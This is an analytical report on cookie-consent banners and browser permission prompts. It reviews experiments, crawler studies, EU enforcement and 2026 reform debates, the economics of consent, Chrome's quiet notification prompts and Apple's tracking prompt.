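The researchers found no such difference. Acceptance was 0.9 points higher in the 10-minute group, and dismissals were 0.3 points lower. They describe this null result as precise, but the margin of error on acceptance is about 7 points either way. The true effect could therefore be anything from a 6-point fall to an 8-point rise, a range that includes effects as large as that of hiding "reject". The two schedules were also fairly similar. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that comparing banners on 30% of sites with banners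 on every site might have produced a different result.

The share of banners that participants closed rose by nearly 2 percentage points a day over the week. The researchers think people were losing interest in the study. Fatigue with banners would produce much the same pattern, and the data cannot distinguish the two explanations because the passage of time cannot be randomised.

### Putting a price on banners

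The experiment shows what people clicked, but not whether they were better off. To estimate that, the researchers built a model of how people choose and used it to compare policies they had not tested.

The model gives refusing a value of 0 and accepting a value of θ, which is positive for people who prefer to accept and negative for people who would rather not. An option hidden behind the settings loses C, the cost of the extra click. The value of closing the banner is

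ρθ + κ₁ + κ₂/t

where ρ is the probability, in the person's own mind, that closing means accepting. The two κ terms represent a general inclination to close banners, which changes with t, the number of days in the study. Each visit also adds a random element, and the person picks whichever option then has the highest value.

The data fit three types of people. "Acceptors", 45% of participants, have a θ of 2.66. "Discerners", 37%, have a θ of 1.21 and are more willing to adjust the settings. "Rejectors", 18%, have a θ of −4.96. In this kind of model, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so a discerner who sees both buttons is e^1.21, or about 3.4, times as likely to accept as to refuse. If "accept" is hidden behind an extra click, its value to a discerner falls by 1.66. The ratio then drops to e^−0.45, or about 0.6, which makes a discerner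 more likely to refuse than to accept.

People in the model choose based on what they expect to happen, so to account for mistaken beliefs, the researchers next calculate welfare from what actually happens. A rejector who closes the banner, sure that this refuses cookies, expects an outcome worth 0, but on a site that treats closing as acceptance, the outcome is worth −4.96. The researchers treat order and colour similarly, because they change the choice without changing what the outcome is worth. They count the time spent on extra clicks as a real loss.

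When describing this step, both versions of the paper reverse the survey's belief shares, reporting that 52% expected acceptance and 22% expected refusal. This is probably a slip in the text, because in the results rejectors gain the most from learning the true default, which makes sense only if many of them were wrong about it.

The last step converts the results into dollars. Opening the settings took participants about 4.07 extra seconds. For someone whose time is worth $42 an hour and who visits 53 sites a week, that adds up to about $2.50 a week (the paper gives $2.60). The model also gives a value for this click in its own units, so comparing the two values gives a rate for converting the model's other estimates into dollars. The table shows the estimates in dollars per person per week.

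| Policy | Average | Acceptors | Discerners | Rejectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice: "reject" hidden, closing accepts | 2.03 | 2.69 | 3.43 | −2.63 |
| EU norm: neutral design, closing refuses | 2.58 | 2.66 | 3.28 | 0.91 |
| Neutral design, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | 3.63 | −0.12 |
| Neutral design, closing accepts, everyone knows it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 3.73 | 0.60 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 7.01 | 5.03 |

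The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows are meaningful. Percentage gains are therefore hard to interpret, including the one in an earlier draft, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin's *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, which reports an 11% gain from the best banner.

### The gain from choosing once in the browser

Replacing the usual American banner with a neutral one is worth about $0.60 a week to users. Making a single choice in the browser is worth $3.70 more than the best banner would be if users had correct beliefs. Discerners also gain from the single choice, although they can no longer treat sites differently.

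Almost all of this gain is saved time. Participants took an average of 7.34 seconds to deal with a neutral banner in free browsing. Over 53 sites, that is about six and a half minutes a week, worth roughly $4 at the average American wage of $36 an hour. This figure assumes that every site shows a banner, which is not the case in the United States. Timing also started when the banner appeared, so it may include time people spent looking at the page behind it.

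The ranking is more certain than the dollar amount. The researchers calculate that the best banner would match the browser setting only if dealing with it took 0.64 seconds. Lin expresses the same break-even point as people valuing their time at $3.10 an hour.

Participants' opinions in the closing survey point in the same direction. 62.4% preferred a tool that would answer all banners for them, while 13.4% preferred to answer site by site. Participants valued the tool at $4 on average, which the researchers take as support for their weekly estimates. But the question about what people would pay didn't mention a week, so the $4 figure and the weekly estimates may not measure the same thing.

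A follow-up survey in autumn 2025 did ask for monthly amounts, from 320 of the original participants, 471 other Americans and 471 people in the EU. Respondents would pay an average of $3.37 a month to get a browser-level control instead of a banner, or would want $23.82 a month to put up with the option they liked less. The model's estimates of about $16 to $20 a month fall within that very wide range.

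The calculation also assumes that the browser's prompt is neutral and that websites obey the user's answer. The economist Jin (2026), who discussed the paper at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, asked whether sites could get round the setting with new pop-ups or fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its technical characteristics.

### Whether closing a banner should count as acceptance

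The most disputable result is that, when each site has to ask separately, people do best on average with a neutral banner that treats dismissal as acceptance. It beats the EU norm by 7 cents a week, and the paper gives no margin of error for this difference. Acceptors gain 26 cents and discerners 35 cents, while rejectors lose $1.03. The average is positive because the first two groups make up 82% of participants. Anyone who thinks a large loss to a minority should weigh more than small gains to a majority could reach the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

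The result also depends on treating clicks on the neutral banner as evidence of what people want. Jin asked whether acceptance rates of 61% to 65% reflect fear of losing convenience more than any benefit from cookies. Some of the participants' explanations suggest this. Asked about a time they had accepted, 21.9% said it was easier and 17.6% said they wanted the site to work properly. A person who dislikes tracking could give either reason. Among the few choices that allowed only some types of cookie, just 7% allowed advertising cookies, though people who open the settings may be unusual. If even a small part of the measured liking for cookies is habit or worry, a 7-cent advantage could disappear.

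The 7 cents is also the difference when many people are wrong about what closing does. The researchers estimated how the acceptance default would perform if everyone understood it, but they reported no such estimate for the refusal default. Their figures therefore don't show which default would be better for people who know what closing does.

The researchers counted only effects on the person who clicks, leaving out effects on others, such as what companies can infer about people who refuse from the data of people who accept. Participants also had to let an extension record their browsing, which may have put off the people who care most about privacy. The follow-up survey found similar attitudes to privacy among other Americans and Europeans, but its respondents also came from Prolific, and it measured what they said about privacy, not how they responded to banners.

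The recommendation to make acceptance the default has become less prominent over time. The October 2025 abstract names acceptance as the best default. The abstract of the January 2026 revision still does, but its introduction instead refers to defaulting people to "the preference of the majority". In *Designing Consent*, their slides for the Federal Trade Commission conference, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) recommended making defaults clear and letting people choose once for all sites. They did not recommend acceptance as the default.

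## How common nudging designs are on websites, and what enforcement changed

Websites offer a one-click refusal much more often than in 2019, when Nouwens and colleagues found that about one in eight of the British banners they examined had one. Recent measurements of how common it has become vary widely. Fines probably caused part of the increase, and the most direct evidence for this comes from France.

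### How a crawler classifies a banner

Researchers measure banner designs with a crawler, a program that opens many websites in a browser and records what appears. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) sent a crawler from the UK to 3,000 sites in May 2026. On each home page, it looked for a box with words about cookies and used the button labels to sort the buttons into accept, reject and settings. It then compared the buttons' colour, size and order to decide whether one stood out. It also accepted the cookies, cleared the browser, came back to refuse them, and counted the requests to known trackers each time. The researchers classified 362 sites by hand.

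Each of these steps can go wrong. In this crawl, 939 of the 3,000 sites failed to load. Many of those addresses belong to internet infrastructure and have no home page, but the researchers later found that the crawler could probably have reached 157 of the failed sites by adding "www." or trying an unencrypted connection. A crawler can also misread labels, which varied widely, with 147 different ones for accepting and 112 for refusing. An earlier tool sometimes clicked "NOT Accept" when it was supposed to accept.

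A crawler can also report that a design has disappeared when the software has failed to recognise it. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, crawled 14,000 sites between January and October 2025. Refusing took more clicks than accepting on 61% of the banners they found on EU sites, but they reported no banners that highlighted the accept button and none that made visitors open a second page to refuse. The second zero is hard to reconcile with the 61%, and other recent crawls found many highlighted accept buttons. The researchers tested their newer checks, including the one that counts clicks, against 500 sites labelled by hand, but reported no such test for the older checks that produced the zeros.

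### What the law requires of a banner

The ePrivacy Directive requires websites to get consent for most cookies. Under the GDPR, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a clear affirmative act, so a website can't treat scrolling or further reading as a yes. It has to ask before it sets the cookies, let visitors decide separately about each purpose, name the companies that will receive the data, and use clear and plain language. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the website must be able to prove that visitors consented.

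The GDPR does not explicitly say that refusing must be as easy as accepting. Regulators infer this from the requirement that consent be freely given and from the rule on withdrawal. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, and a taskforce of European regulators both take this view. The UK regulator goes further and considers a banner non-compliant if it emphasises "agree" over "reject". By contrast, Italy's guidance says the first action open to a visitor should be giving consent, never refusing it. Regulators also disagree about banners that make visitors choose between accepting cookies and paying.

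Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans manipulative design by online platforms, which are services that store users' content and spread it to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. The invented *Gazette* would not count as one merely because readers can comment on its articles. The ban exempts most small firms and any practices that the GDPR already covers, so data protection regulators remain mainly responsible for cookie banners, even on social networks.

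### How many banners offer an equal choice

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 banners on popular UK sites against three minimal conditions. Consent had to be an explicit act, refusing had to take no more clicks than accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the banners met all three. "Accept all" and "reject all" were on the same page in 12.6%, and half had no "reject all" button anywhere. On almost a third, actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site counted as consent. The crawler recognised banners from only five consent management platforms, so these figures cover only sites that used those platforms.

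Later crawls produced very different figures, partly because they counted different things.

| Source | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues (2020) | 680 banners on UK sites, September 2019 | "Accept all" and "reject all" on the same page | 12.6% |
| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 European sites with a banner since 2018, September 2024 | A reject option on any page of the banner | 30.7% |
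| *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* | About 690 banners on EU sites, seen from Paris, December 2024 | Accept and reject buttons on the first page | 60.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | 838 banners on EU sites, 2025 | Refusing takes no more clicks than accepting | About 38% |
| Clarke and Mehrnezhad | 1,058 banners seen from the UK, May 2026 | A direct reject option | 67% |

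The largest survey, *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025), found the least improvement. It examined 254,148 sites in 31 countries and rated only 15% of the banners minimally compliant, barely above the 2019 figure.

The choice of sites explains some of the spread. The two highest figures come from samples in which at least a third of the sites were among the most visited, and those sites have the most to fear from regulators. Human checking probably matters too, because a crawler that misses a reject button counts a fair banner as unfair. The two projects with the highest figures relied most on people to classify what the crawler had found, and the one that reported 60.6% had every screenshot labelled by hand. One-click refusal is therefore clearly common on popular sites, but its frequency on the rest of the web is uncertain.

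Clarke and Mehrnezhad conclude that half of the banners broke UK rules, because 33% had no direct way to refuse and another 17% had one but made "accept" stand out. They also count the 1,003 sites without a banner as violations. This goes too far, because a site that uses only necessary cookies doesn't need a banner, and some of these sites may not be subject to UK law.

In the same crawl, sites with a banner sent an average of 43 requests to trackers before the visitor answered, 219 after acceptance and 45 after refusal. Refusing therefore prevents most of the extra tracking, but it doesn't undo the tracking that had already started. The study focused mainly on blind and partially sighted people, for whom a banner's prominence can depend on screen-reading software. This software announced only 39% of the banners as soon as the page loaded, so some users would have to go through much of the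 page before reaching the consent question.

### Scoring how much a button stands out

Crawlers usually detect prominence by checking whether the accept button has a stronger colour. *Using Salient Object Detection* instead used a computer vision model that scores every pixel of a screenshot from 0 to 255, with higher scores for parts that stand out from the rest. The researchers combined the average and highest scores within each button and counted a banner as visually manipulative if the accept button scored at least 7% higher than the others.

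They applied this test to 894 banners that already had the buttons the law requires. The accept button stood out in 38.0% of them, the reject button in 7.6% and the settings button in 6.2%. A simpler test of colour contrast would have flagged only 27.0%. Contrast with the background influenced a button's score most, but buttons also scored higher near the middle of the page and lower when they looked like links.

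Some sites appear twice among the 894 because the crawler visited from both Paris and New York. The share was 34.7% for the Paris visits alone. The study had no human participants, and the 7% threshold comes from research on how well people notice differences in contrast and size. The score therefore indicates where a design probably draws the eye, but not how many more visitors accept. The experiments on live sites suggest that the increase is small when both options are ordinary buttons.

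### Templates from a few suppliers

Many banners look alike because a few consent management platforms supply them. A typical template has a first page with buttons for accepting or refusing everything, a second page that lists purposes, and a third that lists companies. When a visitor arrives, the platform's code checks for an earlier choice. If there is none, it shows the banner and passes the new choice to the site's advertising systems.

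Website owners can change the template but often don't. In 2019, the median site using the platform Quantcast listed 542 companies. So did the sites at the lower and upper quartiles, which suggests that most owners had kept the list they were given. Across all five suppliers, sites that described the companies they listed used an average of 7,985 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

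Banner wording spreads the same way. Many platforms follow the advertising industry's Transparency and Consent Framework, which defines eleven standard purposes, such as creating profiles for personalised advertising. In *Senseful Consense*, Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) studied the banner texts of 200 websites and rewrote the standard descriptions in plain language. The rewrites lowered the reading level from college graduate to 12-year-old, but could not supply information that the original banners had left out.

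Dimova and colleagues found that the share of European sites using a consent management platform rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024. OneTrust, Cookiebot and a Google service accounted for 62% of those sites, although some may have used the Google service only to deal with ad blockers. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot banners had a reject option on some page, compared with 49% for OneTrust, 27% for banners that websites had built themselves and 13% for Cookies Consent, a tool that was popular in 2018. The suppliers' templates may not have caused these gaps, because site owners who worry about the law may also choose stricter suppliers.

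### Fines and complaints

In the best-known cookie case, which concerned obstruction, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million on 31 December 2021 because visitors to their sites could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave the companies three months to fix this and set a further penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022 Google announced a new banner, which it introduced across the EU. Facebook's owner, Meta, made similar changes outside France.

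In September 2025, the CNIL fined Google €325 million and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. Google had steered people creating an account towards cookies for personalised advertising and had not made clear that advertising cookies were a condition of using its services. Part of Google's fine was for advertisements placed among the messages in Gmail. Shein's website set advertising cookies before visitors had answered and kept setting cookies after they clicked "Reject all", neither of which a crawler that looked only at the buttons would have detected.

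Private organisations can also put pressure on websites. In May 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb began a campaign against more than 500 sites that used OneTrust banners, contacting the owners before it filed formal complaints. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% to 47% between March 2021 and December 2022. The share was also rising on other sites, so the campaign cannot account for the whole increase.

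### Whether enforcement changed the designs

Researchers need to see the same sites before and after a decision to tell an effect of enforcement from a general trend. Dimova and colleagues reconstructed old banners from two web archives and classified them at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. A changing sample cannot explain the rise, because the sites stayed the same. These shares are probably too low, however, because the method detected only 53% of the banners that people found by hand and missed many supplied by consent management platforms, which offer a reject option more often.

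After the fines of December 2021, reject options spread faster on French sites than across the 30 countries as a whole. The researchers report that 16% more French sites had a reject option by March 2022 and a further 22% by September, while the increase across all 30 countries was 7.5% for the whole of 2022. French sites had shown no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the deadline for following it passed in March 2021. This timing suggests that the fines, rather than the recommendation, persuaded website owners to change their designs.

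The French sample had only 81 sites, so a few owners could change the result noticeably. One of the paper's authors works at the CNIL. On the other hand, Google's new banner appeared across the EU, and other companies may have copied it. If so, the fines also influenced the comparison countries, so the gap between France and the average understates the fines' effect.

In a second wave between December 2023 and September 2024, reject buttons increased by 8.8% across all countries. The researchers suggest that European guidelines from October 2023 may have contributed. But those guidelines cover which tracking techniques need consent, not how a banner should look, so the cause is unclear.

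Comparisons between countries are less convincing. Compliance correlated more strongly with whether a country's regulator had published guidance (0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with the number of cookie cases there (0.42), which is surprising given what happened in France. Countries where people care more about privacy may have both stricter regulators and better banners. There are also exceptions such as Slovakia, which had no recorded cases and no guidance, but where 43% of banners had a reject option in 2024, slightly more than in France.

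The 2025 survey by Nouwens and colleagues found little evidence that guidance and fines had raised compliance, while the choice of consent management platform explained 18% of the variation. Dimova and colleagues instead attribute the improvement in banners mostly to website owners, because banners that sites built themselves improved at about the same time as those supplied by platforms. These findings are compatible, because a site's platform can help predict whether its banner complies today even if the owner's fear of a fine determines when the banner changes.

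Comparing visits from two countries in the same week is another way to rule out a general trend. In December 2024, non-EU sites put accept and reject buttons on the first page of 68.5% of the banners they showed to a visitor in Paris, but 28.2% of those they showed to a visitor in New York. A worldwide change in designers' taste would have affected both. The comparison isn't exact, because many of these sites showed New Yorkers no banner at all, but the gap is large. It reflects European law as a whole, so it doesn't show how much is due to the text of the rules and how much to the threat of fines.

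Pre-ticked boxes seem to have almost vanished after the EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in the Planet49 case in October 2019. They appeared in 56.2% of the banners that Nouwens and colleagues examined shortly before the ruling, and in 1.3% of those on EU sites in December 2024. This comparison exaggerates the fall because the earlier crawl also counted boxes on the banners' later pages, while the 2024 crawl used screenshots of the first page.

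Some website owners may have switched to permitted designs that encourage consent once they could no longer hide the option to refuse. Among banners with all the required buttons, the accept button stood out in 42.4% on EU sites and 28.6% on other sites. Banners that demand either consent or payment appeared on 6.3% of EU sites, up from 0.7% of sites in a 2022 study, and on none of the sites outside the EU. But the prominence figures come from a single month, so they cannot show that any particular site made such a switch.

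None of these before-and-after measurements recorded what visitors clicked. The experiments with hidden reject buttons imply that acceptance fell on European sites that moved the button to the first page, but no one knows by how much.

### Where the reforms stand in December 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Article 88b would have let people set their choice once, for example in the browser, and required websites to respect it. Farronato and colleagues calculated that a similar option would save users the most time.

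The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the article on 18 June 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, describes intensive lobbying beforehand and says that Germany and Google opposed the article. In September, nineteen digital rights groups asked legislators to restore it.

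The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October still contains no such duty for browsers. It would make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Sites would also no longer need consent for cookies that measure ads matched to a page's content or limit how often a visitor sees the same ad.

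None of this is law yet. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in the European Parliament as far apart. KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

The UK relaxed its rules in February 2026. Websites there no longer need consent for some analytics and security cookies, but they must still inform visitors and let them opt out.

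The Digital Fairness Act is at an earlier stage, since the Commission proposed it only in November. Its ban on manipulative design would reach businesses that the Digital Services Act does not cover, such as the *Gazette*, but Parliament and the Council can still change that wording before they vote.

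## What consent is worth to a company, and what changes when a platform designs the prompt

Fines make steering more expensive, but a company also considers what it gains. The profit from a prompt design d is, in its simplest form,

profit(d) = a(d) × v − c(d)

where a is the number of consents the design produces, v is the value of one consent, and c is the expected cost in fines, complaints and lost trust. "Expected" means that each cost counts in proportion to its probability, so a 1% chance of a $500,000 fine counts as $5,000. The value v is a difference. It is what the company earns from a person who consents, minus what it would have earned from the same person anyway.

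Suppose the *Gazette* has 12 million visits a year and asks for consent on each one. As before, visitors accept on 60% of visits with the neutral banner and 66% when "Accept all" is green. The other values are also invented. A consent is worth 2 cents, the neutral banner carries no risk, and the green button costs $4,000 a year in complaints and lost readers, plus some chance of a $500,000 fine.

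| Banner | Consents a year | Income from consent | Expected cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7,200,000 | $144,000 | $0 | $144,000 |
| Green button, 1% yearly chance of a fine | 7,920,000 | $158,400 | $9,000 | $149,400 |
| Green button, 3% yearly chance of a fine | 7,920,000 | $158,400 | $19,000 | $139,400 |

The green button adds 720,000 consents worth $14,400, so it is profitable if the yearly chance of a fine is below about 2.1%. At a 1% chance, it is profitable only if each consent is worth more than 1.25 cents. A site with ten times the traffic would gain ten times as much, so a fine of the same size would hardly deter it.

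### What a tracked visitor earns

Ad prices give a first estimate of v. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) compares what publishers received for ads with and without user tracking. In the EU, a thousand ads brought in an average of $7.82 with tracking and $5.86 without it, or 25% less. In the United States, the averages were $8.58 and $4.72, or 45% less. For a visit with ten ads, the difference is about 2 cents in the EU and 4 cents in the United States. These are raw averages, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the visitors. A few European publishers earned more without tracking.

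Random assignment avoids that problem. Ravichandran and Korula (2019), who worked at Google, reported on an experiment that disabled cookies for a small, random share of users. Average revenue from those users fell by 52% at the 500 largest publishers.

In a later experiment, supervised by the UK's competition regulator, Google assigned Chrome users to browse with third-party cookies, without them, or with Google's proposed replacement. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, by Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, uses the experiment to study more than 200 million ad impressions at over 5,000 publishers. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, which discloses funding from the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, reports that removing the cookies cut publishers' ad revenue by about 35% worldwide and 66% in the EU. The trade publication MediaCat, in *Study*, reports a 29.1% reduction.

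Other estimates vary even more. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023) reviews losses from 6% to 65%, though the lowest figure refers to advertisers' bids and the highest to ad effectiveness. If a visit with ten ads earns 7.8 cents with tracking, a consent is worth about half a cent at the lowest loss and about 5 cents at the highest. This range is rough because it combines figures from different studies, but the *Gazette*'s break-even value of 1.25 cents is well inside it, so the same green button could make money for one publisher and lose money for another.

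The experiments may overstate what publishers would lose if everyone refused cookies, because advertisers could shift their spending to users who still had cookies. If nobody had cookies, some of that spending would probably return. The comparison is about right, however, for a single site deciding whether to seek a few more consents. The site also has little reason to care how willingly a visitor agreed, since an advertiser can use the cookie either way.

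### Testing for more consent

Some consent management platforms sell tools for increasing opt-in rates. OneTrust's product pages offer "consent rate optimization", which lets a website show different banners to different visitors and compare the opt-in rates. Didomi and Usercentrics also advertise these comparisons, known as A/B testing. The product pages are evidence that websites will pay for higher rates, but they don't reliably show how much the rates rise. A website could also use the same tools to find the clearest banner.

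The tests measure only part of a banner's effect on profit, though. A site owner can see within days which banner gets more consents, but a fine may take years and lost trust may never show up in the figures. A team that picks the winner of each test could therefore end up with a banner that steers people toward accepting, even if nobody meant to mislead them.

The best-known documented case of a company apparently understanding the effect of its design involves a subscription. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had signed people up for Prime, its paid membership, without their consent. According to the complaint, shoppers at checkout had trouble finding the option to buy without joining. Cancelling took at least six clicks over four pages, and employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The FTC also alleged that managers slowed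 or rejected changes to make cancelling easier because those changes hurt Amazon's revenue.

In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing, so there was no verdict on the allegations about managers' motives. It had to pay $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) and provide a clear button for declining Prime.

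Amazon Prime cost $139 a year when the FTC sued, so even after the cost of deliveries and films, one extra sign-up could be worth far more than a cookie consent. The legal cost also turned out to be high, and other subscription sellers can now use the settlement to estimate what they risk. Companies that run cookie banners can use the French fines over hidden refusal buttons in a similar way.

### Chrome's quieter prompts

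When a website wants to send notifications, such as news alerts after the reader has left, the browser draws the permission prompt. Most people don't want these notifications. *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 800 million responses from over 300 million Chrome installations in March 2020. Users granted 10% of requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. On Android, where the prompt blocked the page, they denied an average of 54% of requests. On desktop, where they could keep reading, they denied 15% and mostly dismissed or ignored the rest.

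The researchers, who all worked at Google, tried a less prominent version. On desktop, a small crossed-out bell in the address bar showed that Chrome had already blocked notifications. A user who wanted them had to click the bell and then "Allow for this site". The default was still refusal, but accepting took more effort.

The first test ran for a week in September 2019 on random samples of people using a trial version of Chrome. On desktop, an animated bell cut the grant rate by 79% and a still one by 93%. Three Android versions cut the grant rate on Android by 81% to 98%. These are relative changes, so a 79% cut would lower a 10% grant rate to about 2%. Even the 79% cut is a larger relative drop than Farronato and colleagues measured when they hid "accept" on cookie banners.

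Google chose the animated bell for desktop and a narrow bar for Android, but did not want to show these quiet prompts to everyone, since some people do want notifications. It used them for people who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days, and on sites where an unusually high share of visitors refused. Chrome kept showing the ordinary prompt to 30% of those sites' visitors, so that a site could return to normal if its refusal rate fell.

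A ten-day test of this targeting in March 2020 covered more than 40 million Chrome installations. Half could get quiet prompts, while the rest always got the ordinary one. The table shows the percentage of each user's prompts that ended each way, averaged across users.

| Response | Desktop, ordinary only | Desktop, with quieting | Android, ordinary only | Android, with quieting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
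| Granted | 10.0 | 9.8 | 20.1 | 19.1 |
| Denied | 14.5 | 11.5 | 56.1 | 38.5 |
| Ignored | 39.6 | 44.4 | 4 | 20 |

Quieting prompts spared many Android users from having to refuse, and websites lost about one grant per hundred prompts. But these averages include many people who never saw a quiet prompt. In the earlier test, the quiet design deterred most people who would have said yes, so the overall loss stays small only if the design is shown mainly to people who would probably refuse anyway.

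Chrome later used a machine-learning model to make that choice. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts, partly from a user's recent answers, whether she is very unlikely to grant a request. On desktop, it handled 43% of notification prompts and quieted 96% of those. Users granted fewer than 1% of the quieted requests, which the researchers count as 99% precision.

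That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because a quiet prompt is harder to notice and to accept. The researchers acknowledge that it reflects users' ability to grant the request as well as their intent. In their survey of 13,109 people who had just received a quieted prompt, 51% had not noticed it and only 40% had a useful idea of how to override it. A quarter of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the site's request, far more than the 1% who actually did. Given this gap, the 99% figure alone can't show that the model judged users' wishes correctly. But the gap doesn't mean that Chrome wrongly silenced a quarter of requests, because people often don't act on stated intentions and only about 1.3% of those invited took the survey. Of the respondents, 84% called the quieting at least moderately helpful.

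### Permission for one visit

Since version 116, desktop Chrome has also let users grant temporary permission for location, camera and microphone. The earlier prompt had "Allow" and "Block", both permanent. The new one has "Allow this time", "Allow on every visit" and "Don't allow", with a cross to close it. Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* explains that the temporary permission ends when the user closes or leaves the page, after 16 hours at most, or after five minutes in the background if the page is not using the camera or microphone.

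Google expected the one-time option to make people more willing to try a feature and less willing to grant permanent access, but its announcement includes no measurement of either effect. The change could raise the grant rate while reducing how much access websites have, so a count of grants alone would be misleading. In Firefox and Safari, one-time permission is the default for the camera and microphone, as Bruaroey (2025) notes in *One-time permissions are here to stay!*, while Chrome offers it as one of two ways to grant access.

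### Timing and stated reasons

A website or app that cannot change the prompt can still choose when to trigger it and what to tell people first. *Understanding User Consent Choices* (Elbitar, 2025) tested both in an experiment with 473 people on Mechanical Turk. Each used four mock-up apps and said whether they would grant a permission. The request came when the app opened or when the participant reached the feature that needed it, with or without a short reason.

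The predicted grant rate was 74% for an early request without a reason and 92% for a later request with one. Elbitar also reports increases of 48% for asking later and 173% for giving a reason. These are increases in the odds, so a 74% grant rate would rise to about 81% with a later request alone and 89% with a reason alone. The participants risked none of their own data, so the high rates may not carry over to real apps.

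Giving a true and relevant reason is open persuasion, and participants who received one felt better informed. Yet they correctly recalled any of its content in only 49% of their answers, so some may have responded more to the presence of an explanation than to what it said. And 37% thought the operating system had written the reason, when the app's developer had. An app can apparently gain some of the platform's credibility just by showing its own message before the official prompt.

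Data from real browsing also suggest that people grant more requests when they have just interacted with the page, but this evidence is weaker. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, used records from more than 100 million desktop Chrome installations. People granted 9.0% of location requests that appeared without any recent click or keystroke on the page, and 27.4% of those that followed one within five seconds. For notifications, the rates were 10.4% and 19.9%. Websites that wait for a click may also have a better use for the permission, such as a shop finder, so timing may explain only part of the difference. The type of permission mattered more than timing, as people granted about 67% of camera requests even without a recent click.

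*Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) compared the messages websites show around browser prompts with Chrome's records of how users responded. Grant rates were 41% higher where the page used an overlay before or alongside the prompt. The websites chose their own designs, so this was not an experiment either, but the result suggests that websites can restore some of the prominence that their requests lose in the browser's own design.

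Some websites go further and deceive people. In *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt*, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes sites that tell visitors to "click allow to prove you are not a robot". Even though the browser then shows its standard prompt, a "yes" is no evidence of what the visitor wanted. Chromium suggests a button that the browser draws inside the page, with wording the site cannot change.

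Google has since tested such a button, which makes it easier to share a location or a camera, although the company had made notifications harder to accept. The property site Immobiliare.it recorded 20% more successful location requests with the button, according to Google's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element*. At the video-calling company Zoom, camera and microphone errors fell by 46.9%, but Google's *Rethink web permissions* describes this as a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

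### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to show Apple's prompt before they track people for advertising. The app decides when to show it and can add a sentence of explanation. Apple wrote the question, which is whether to allow the app to "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites", and the two answers, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Both take one tap. The refusal comes first, and "track" sounds worse than "personalised advertising", which an app maker would probably have used. Apple uses "Personalized Ads" in the prompt for its own advertising.

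Opt-in figures for Apple's tracking prompt come mainly from companies that sell measurement services to app makers and advertisers, and the figures vary. AppsFlyer reported in 2022 that 46% of people who saw the prompt allowed tracking. Flurry's worldwide figure that year was about 25%, and Adjust reported an average of 34% for 2023. The companies work with different apps and count users differently. None of them compared Apple's prompt with a neutrally worded one for these figures, so the figures don't show how much Apple's design affected the opt-in rate.

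Apple presents the prompt as a privacy protection, and it does let people refuse something apps used to do without asking. But Apple also sells advertising in its App Store and takes a commission on many app purchases and subscriptions. It could gain if rivals' advertising became less effective, or if apps began charging users because ads paid less.

Competition authorities have objected to Apple treating other companies' consent requests differently from its own. In a preliminary assessment in February 2025, Germany's Bundeskartellamt found that the prompts for Apple's apps encouraged users to agree, while those for other companies' apps steered them toward refusing. Users could face up to four consent prompts in another company's app, but no more than two in Apple's.

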